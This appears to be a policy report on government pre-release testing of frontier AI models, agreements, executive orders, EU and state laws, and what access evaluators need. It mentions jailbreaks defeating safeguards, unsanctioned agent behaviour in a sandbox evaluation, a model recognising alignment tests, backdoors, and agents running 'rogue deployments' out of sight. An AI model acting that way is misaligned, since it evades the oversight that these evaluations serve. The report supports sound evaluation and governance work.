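# Government access to AI models before release, and the reporting of serious AI incidents

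## Background: who tests models, who receives reports, and why

Governments learn about the most capable AI models mainly by testing them, preferably before release, and by receiving reports from the companies behind them when something has gone badly wrong. A company that trains and releases AI models is called a developer, or a provider in EU law. Testing and reporting are both recent practices. Britain began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. Developers have had to report serious incidents with the most advanced models since August 2025 under EU law and since January 2026 under California law.

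### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for size or training compute, because the frontier keeps moving. A company has to be able to tell whether a law covers it, so statutes mostly rely on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls such thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as the threshold value.

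An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The same model can power a chatbot or an agent, but a mistake can do more harm in an agent because the agent takes actions instead of only producing text.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. They are separate from capability, so a model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen may still be able to. If it is, a user can get the answer by finding wording that bypasses the refusal (a "jailbreak"). In April 2024 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, examined publicly available language models and found their safeguards vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks.

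An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testing in which evaluators act as attackers and look for weaknesses is usually called red teaming. Evaluators run the riskier tests in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, whose computers should have no connection to real systems. An agent can then try to break into a mock company network without harming anyone. This protection depends on how well the isolation is engineered. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behavior during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, and in October 2026 it described recent changes to the security of its testing and the work that remained.

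### What developers know and governments do not

A developer observes a model during training, usually uses it internally before anyone outside the company has access, and keeps the usage logs after release. Without an agreement or law that gives it more access, a government sees about what a paying customer sees. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" across the industry, with limited information in areas including training data sources, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release.

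Money and scientists alone do not give a government access to unreleased AI models. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing program with more than 80 scientists and the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the program can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot examine models before release.

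Companies also have little reason to volunteer bad news that a competitor or a plaintiff could use. California's emergency agency, Cal OES, makes a milder version of this argument for compulsory reporting. On the web page where it takes reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but finds that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

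Developers also lack information that governments hold. A developer whose model answers questions about nuclear weapons fluently may have no lawful way to check whether the answers are right, because the people who could tell hold security clearances. This is a good part of the case for government testers rather than the private evaluators that developers hire.

By May 2026 the US government's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. But the complaint is partly right,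 because the center could test the unreleased models only with their developers' agreement.

### Before release and after

Testing before release is meant to find out what a model could do. If a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, or find and exploit software flaws unaided, a government wants to know while the developer can still add safeguards, delay the release or warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Testing is limited by what testers think to look for, how much time they have and which version they receive. After release, customers combine the model with tools, permissions and other agents that no tester saw. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh attribute much of the newer risk to these combinations rather than to any single output.

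Incident reporting covers harms that testing misses. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it is needed because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm. In slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notification comes after the event, within a set period, and information typically flows one way, from company to government. The Forum distinguishes reporting from information sharing, which is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It also distinguishes reporting from incident response, the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which may still be needed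 after a company files its report.

An authority receives a report only after an event has happened, and only if the company noticed the event and judged it reportable. Neither testing nor reporting can therefore replace the other, and which deserves more effort depends on the harm. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh prioritize prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want dangerous capabilities evaluated before deployment, because waiting to learn from the first case would do too much harm. They also assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

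Developers run their newest models internally, often as agents, well before release, and the models can cause incidents there, as happened more than once in 2026. A government that tracks incidents only from the release date will miss these.

### The public bodies

In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It cannot require a company to hand over a model. In May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's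 Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill the following month to establish the center in law.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The center is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but CAISI remains the more familiar name.

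CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which gives it access to expertise that a standards agency lacks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They help design and run tests in fields such as nuclear security and critical infrastructure. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) gives one aim as passing the findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

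The National Security Agency (NSA), a member of the taskforce, also has a separate role. It is the US signals-intelligence service and defends the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows a great deal about breaking into computers. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026), the NSA's director determines which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models", the class for which the order sets up voluntary early access.

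Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI tests leading models in cooperation with their developers and shares its findings with them and the rest of government. It does not certify models, and the trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label them "safe" or "unsafe".

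The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and it is the only one of these bodies with the legal power to demand access to a model. It has more than 125 staff in six units, one of them for AI safety, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are building one of the most advanced models, must assess and reduce the systemic risks, and must report serious incidents to the Office. The Office's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists them. The Office may request information or access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and make a provider restrict, withdraw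 or recall a model. It still prefers to begin with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, a working discussion with the company. Most of the relevant developers have also signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which signatories use to show that they comply with the Act.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, but does not test models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it, and members of the public can too. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries partly cover the period before release.

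Cal OES must produce an annual report (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public will see less of them, because the California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial intelligence models* exempts the reports from the state's public-records law.

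### From Bletchley to the renamings, 2023–2025

Government testing of frontier models goes back to the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments and leading companies agreed there to work together on testing the next generation of models. Although the agreement had no legal force, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the same month, and by February 2024 the institute had reported that it had begun testing models before release. Its first public overview, in December 2025, drew on two years of results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas tested as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people.

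The United States began by requiring companies to report on their models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make companies training the largest models tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their red teaming. It did not give officials the right to test models. Republicans opposed the order almost from the start. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal it as a hindrance to innovation, a pledge quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

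The voluntary half of Biden's policy lasted longer. His administration had created a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their major new models before and after release. The TRAINS Taskforce followed in November. None of this depended on the reporting order, and Trump's administration kept it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick spoke of leaving behind regulation "used under the guise of national security". As Tom's Hardware observes, the center's core work hardly changed, and it went on evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

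Britain had already changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name that February, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. The British institute, too, continued to test unreleased models.

At the end of 2025, the US federal government had testers, but developers had no general duty to report to it. The testers relied on companies taking part, in NIST's words, "on a voluntary basis". EU law imposed duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. California had enacted its statute three months earlier, and it would take effect on January 1, 2026.

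## Choosing the basis for access: agreement, pressure or law

A government that wants to test a model before release can ask the developer for access, pressure the developer to grant it, or pass a law that entitles officials to it. Until spring 2026 the United States only asked for access. Then Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Within six months federal officials had signed new testing agreements, set up an early-access scheme by executive order, used export controls against two Anthropic models and collected public pledges from six companies. In the same period the EU's power to demand access took effect, and Illinois passed a law on outside auditors.

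### Voluntary agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says they cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and research. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson called both partnerships "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

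These agreements give testers access that a customer couldn't buy. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing, some of which can take place in classified settings. The developer gets feedback that it may use to improve the product. It also has one main office to deal with, because Secretary Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's primary federal contact for testing. A developer that declines gives up these benefits but faces no formal penalty.

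The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. The May agreements added three companies, but Meta does not appear in the announcement.

Britain relies on the same kind of cooperation. Its government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. Developers get the institute's findings in return for cooperating, and nothing obliges them to continue.

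NIST's announcement summarizes CAISI's agreements but does not reproduce their text. Such an agreement has to settle at least seven matters. The public knows something about most of them, but rarely the details that would decide a dispute.

| Clause | What the parties have to settle | What NIST has announced about CAISI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, and which risks testers may look for | Capabilities and risks relevant to national security |
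| Timing | When access starts, how long it lasts, whether release waits for results | Access before and after release; no number of days |
| Model versions | Early or final version, with or without safeguards | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards; no stated duty to do so |
| Confidentiality | Who in government sees the model and the results | Evaluators from across government may take part; testing may be classified |
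| Permitted use | Whether agencies may use the model or the findings for anything except testing | The work should inform government about AI capabilities and international competition; no stated limits |
| Feedback | What testers tell the developer, and how soon | Information-sharing that leads to voluntary improvements; no deadlines |
| Exit | How either side leaves, and what happens to copies and results | Nothing |

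The clause on permitted use is probably the most likely to cause trouble, because some agencies that test models also want to use them. The NSA kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon moved to remove the company's products from military work, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer that hands over a model without its safeguards will want a written assurance that nobody can use the test copy for operations.

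### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. In section 3, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a scheme for early access, in consultation with NIST and others. The scheme works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
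2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure.
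4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the window back from the developer's planned release to the trusted partners. In a staged rollout, the government's head start could therefore end weeks before the public launch. Press accounts, including Business Standard's, often describe the window as 30 days before public release, which is a later date.

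The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements because its threshold considers only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

Paragraph (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck doubts that the president could have gone further. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, he calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" without Congress, because existing national-security statutes offer no obvious basis for making companies submit models. President Biden's 2023 order is consistent with this view, since it required companies to submit reports but not the models themselves. But paragraph (c) restricts only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies'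 powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The 30-day period was a compromise. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, Tom's Hardware reports. By May the draft made vetting voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign that version on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and worried about the race with China.

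LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* relays Politico's account of three camps inside the administration. Sacks favored innovation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily, which is largely what the order provides. As far as the public accounts show, nobody in the dispute based a proposed number of days on how long a competent evaluation takes.

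Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay, since "practically the same document" was eventually signed. Cooksey also reported that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies asked to keep running A/B tests (trials that compare versions of a model) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

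The White House has not made the framework public, but people familiar with it described parts of it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Reviewers would come from various parts of the administration instead of one office, so companies would lose some of the convenience that CAISI had offered them in May.

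The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A developer that finds a problem after release can patch or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

A participating developer gets closer security cooperation with the government and an early answer on whether its model is covered. It may also face what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions" about architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The order sets no penalty for declining to participate, and the Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines, or if officials define covered models too narrowly or review them too briefly.

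Choosing partners together gives officials a say in which firms get a powerful tool first. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such a role against companies in conflict with the administration.

### Purchasing, export controls and the threat of regulation

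A government can also press developers for access by using powers unrelated to testing. For instance, it buys a great deal of software and could refuse to buy from developers that withhold their unreleased models. By August 2026, the administration had not publicly confirmed any such condition, according to Campus Technology.

The Pentagon had already shown what losing government business could mean for a developer. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after he and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, the company's family of models. The designation bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. The dispute was about use rather than testing, but any developer considering refusing access would have noticed it. Purchasing pressure can help the government get access from companies that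 sell to it or its contractors, but it hardly works at all on others.

Export controls were much more forceful. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, June 12, 2026). The Commerce Department then required a license for supplying either model to anyone outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

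The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for a limited set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. It did so after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised them access to the safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government testing. In under three weeks, officials had obtained a fuller public promise than anything in section 3 of the order.

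The technical grounds for the controls look weak. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one working exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took a widely used model offline over a capability that other models on the market already had. Anthropic argued at the time, in a statement carried by LBC, that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

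CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but it did not prevent the crisis. The agreement gave testers access, but it evidently did not settle, in a way both sides accepted, what would count as a bad result or what officials could do about one.

OpenAI faced government limits two weeks later. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when officials asked it to limit the release. On June 26 the company began with a small group of trusted partners and shared their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners at launch. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That is partly fair, since the company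 had been cooperating since before the export controls, but it is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's flagship model offline.

This kind of pressure works quickly and needs no new law. But export controls only stop a company from distributing a model, so testers get access only if the developer offers it so that it can distribute the model again. The outcome also depends on how officials view each company, and Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on.

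The threat of regulation is milder and slower. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A company that doesn't want such a law has a reason to show that voluntary testing works. The threat has less effect on companies that would welcome a law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 27 that both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for a codified review process to replace case-by-case decisions.

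### Public pledges

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for unintended access to computer systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor will assess both, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

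None of the four layers gives the government a model to test. The outside check comes from an auditor that the company hires, and the reports go to the company's own board. The Accord's main use to a government that wants early access is indirect, because a developer with working internal monitoring will have more to tell official testers, if it chooses to tell them.

The companies get the president's endorsement of what he called "self-policing". They also get some protection against legislation, since the text suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump described it as "morally binding", and companies face no formal penalty for staying out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the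 meeting and did not sign.

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors could therefore be hired a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The dates are still useful because outsiders can see on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor.

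The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring sees a possible antitrust problem in this, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among the companies to "pace" AI development. If a law set the standards, competitors would not need to agree on them in private.

### Statutory power

Since August the EU has been able to examine a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists two grounds on which the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel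 of independent experts.

The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. If that is not enough, the Commission can request access, stating the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the time limit, and the fines for refusal. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

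How much access this means became clear only in July, with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, up to the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot provide a connection too slow to use. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

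The provider cannot refuse the request, but it has procedural protections. It learns the reasons for the request and can object to an expert who lacks independence, for example because of a recent contract with a competitor. The experts must also protect its business secrets. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases of serious risk, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

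Article 92 is far-reaching, but it does not create a routine test before each release. The AI Office has to choose a model, establish a ground, consult the Board and issue a request, and the article does not require the developer to delay the release in the meantime. CAISI has no legal power, but it may well get access to a cooperative developer's new model sooner than the AI Office does.

Illinois law requires large AI developers to give access to an outside auditor rather than a government tester. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement begins in 2028 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins, civil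 penalties can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may impose strict security measures, such as requiring review on its premises and banning note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

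The audit checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass. The state gets no access to the model, and a yearly audit will often come after the releases that matter. SB 315 is therefore a weak route to testing before release. However, someone outside the company will read its internal documents every year, and the company cannot opt out. A provision in the engrossed text that could matter more in the long run lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard includes audits and incident reporting that are at least as strict.

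### Speed and cooperation against reliability

Agreements have produced results much faster than laws. CAISI had finished dozens of evaluations before the Commission could enforce any request for access, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Legislatures also have to define which models a law covers, and those definitions become outdated as models change. Agreements are easier to amend, and NIST says it drafted the CAISI agreements with this flexibility in mind.

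Critics of compulsion argue that it would slow releases. OpenAI made a version of this argument in a post announcing the limited preview of GPT-5.6, objecting that the process kept the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer networks. Officials caused that delay by controlling who could have the model, and a right to test does not have to include that control. Under Article 92, for example, the Commission can demand access but has no power to approve each release. The delays of June 2026 came under a nominally voluntary system, and nobody could say in advance how long they would last. A fixed statutory window of 14 or 30 days would at least have let the companies plan.

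A fixed window can still delay a release. Government tests could run alongside the developer's final checks so that little time is lost, but that works best with an unfinished model. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies in August to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing those versions gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them without delaying the launch.

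The worry that developers would share less under compulsion is more serious. A legal order can compel a developer to hand over weights and documents, but it is much less able to make engineers point out an odd result that deserves a closer look, or warn early of a problem nobody has asked about yet. The AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the Act, so a provider has good reason to have its lawyers review every answer. The Commission evidently expected some resistance, since its July regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. No one yet knows whether compulsion makes developers less candid, because the power is four months old.

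The United States has this problem too, even though access there is voluntary. CAISI's parent department, Commerce, imposed the export controls on Anthropic, so a developer that shares an alarming result with CAISI now has to consider what the rest of the department might do with it. In June the testers' judgment of Fable 5's safeguards happened to favor the company, but their next judgment might not.

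Agreements are weakest on reliability, because a developer that has something to hide or is in a hurry can decline, and a government would most want to test that developer. Companies that cooperate also face delays and questions, while a rival that stays out launches sooner. This helps explain why Anthropic wants rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to its competitors, and why it asked for a statutory process on the day it took its models offline. Companies that ask for a law also hope to shape it, but their requests are still evidence against the idea that any legal duty would end cooperation.

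The better course is probably a short law supplemented by agreements. The law would specify which models developers must submit, how long testers can examine them and the minimum access testers must have. It would also need to limit what testers may pass on to the officials who impose penalties, except in cases of immediate danger, or developers will tell testers only what they must. Agreements could cover things that are hard to compel, such as staff help, computing power and early warnings.

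## Specifying what evaluators receive

A law or agreement that promises testers "access" to a model settles very little about what they will receive, because the word could mean a login to the product customers will use, or the model's weights, the company's logs and a desk in its office. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the field has no agreed meaning of "minimum" or "sufficient" access. Negotiators do better to start with the safety questions the government wants answered, then list the access needed to answer each one.

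### From the finished product to the company's files

The shallowest form of access is to the finished product with all its safeguards on. Testers send requests and study the replies, as any customer could. This shows what the public could get from the model, including through jailbreaks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red teamers found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber help from GPT-5.5 across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Although a successful attack is conclusive, a failed one proves little, because a refusal does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or only withholds it.

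To tell these apart, testers need a version with safeguards reduced or removed. The developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and replies, though the model may still refuse, or it can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison based partly on companies' own survey answers, lists filters-off access as the deepest access Google DeepMind gave outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had supplied helpful-only models. A helpful-only model shows roughly what an attacker would have if every safeguard failed. Testers who have to judge a release also need the protected version, to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

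Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers may see only a summary of it. The raw text helps testers work out why a model did what it did. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have had no reason to be cautious about the good result. Even the raw reasoning doesn't show what the model would do when it doesn't suspect a test, and a model can act on considerations that it never writes down.

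The right to fine-tune lets testers train the model further on their own examples, to check whether a little extra training would undo its refusals or bring out an ability that testers had missed with prompts alone. For example, a tester might train a model on a few hundred compliant answers about laboratory work and see whether it begins to answer questions about dangerous viruses. This matters most when outsiders will also be able to fine-tune the model, because the weights are open or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The experiment cannot show how the unmodified model behaves, and with too much training testers may teach the model the skill they meant to uncover.

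Access to internals covers a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. This access can help testers look for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Testers who can only send requests would have to guess the trigger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider backdoors very hard to detect by sending requests alone, even for evaluators who have the full training data. But researchers can interpret only part of what they find inside a model, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that nothing is there. Inspecting internals also doesn't show how the company would respond to misuse.

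Testers can study a model's internals without holding a copy of its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's system but cannot copy the weights. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that by November OpenAI had arranged for researchers from Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpreting models, to work inside OpenAI and analyze model internals.

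Evaluators can use documents, logs and staff interviews to answer questions about the company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could test the models to see whether the agents had the necessary skills, but it needed the information about monitoring to judge whether anyone would have caught them.

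Reading the files also lets an evaluator check a company's written argument. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research, it saw five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But files record only what a company believes or has chosen to write down. If an internal report gives a filter's success rate as 99%, testers still have to attack the filter to check that figure.

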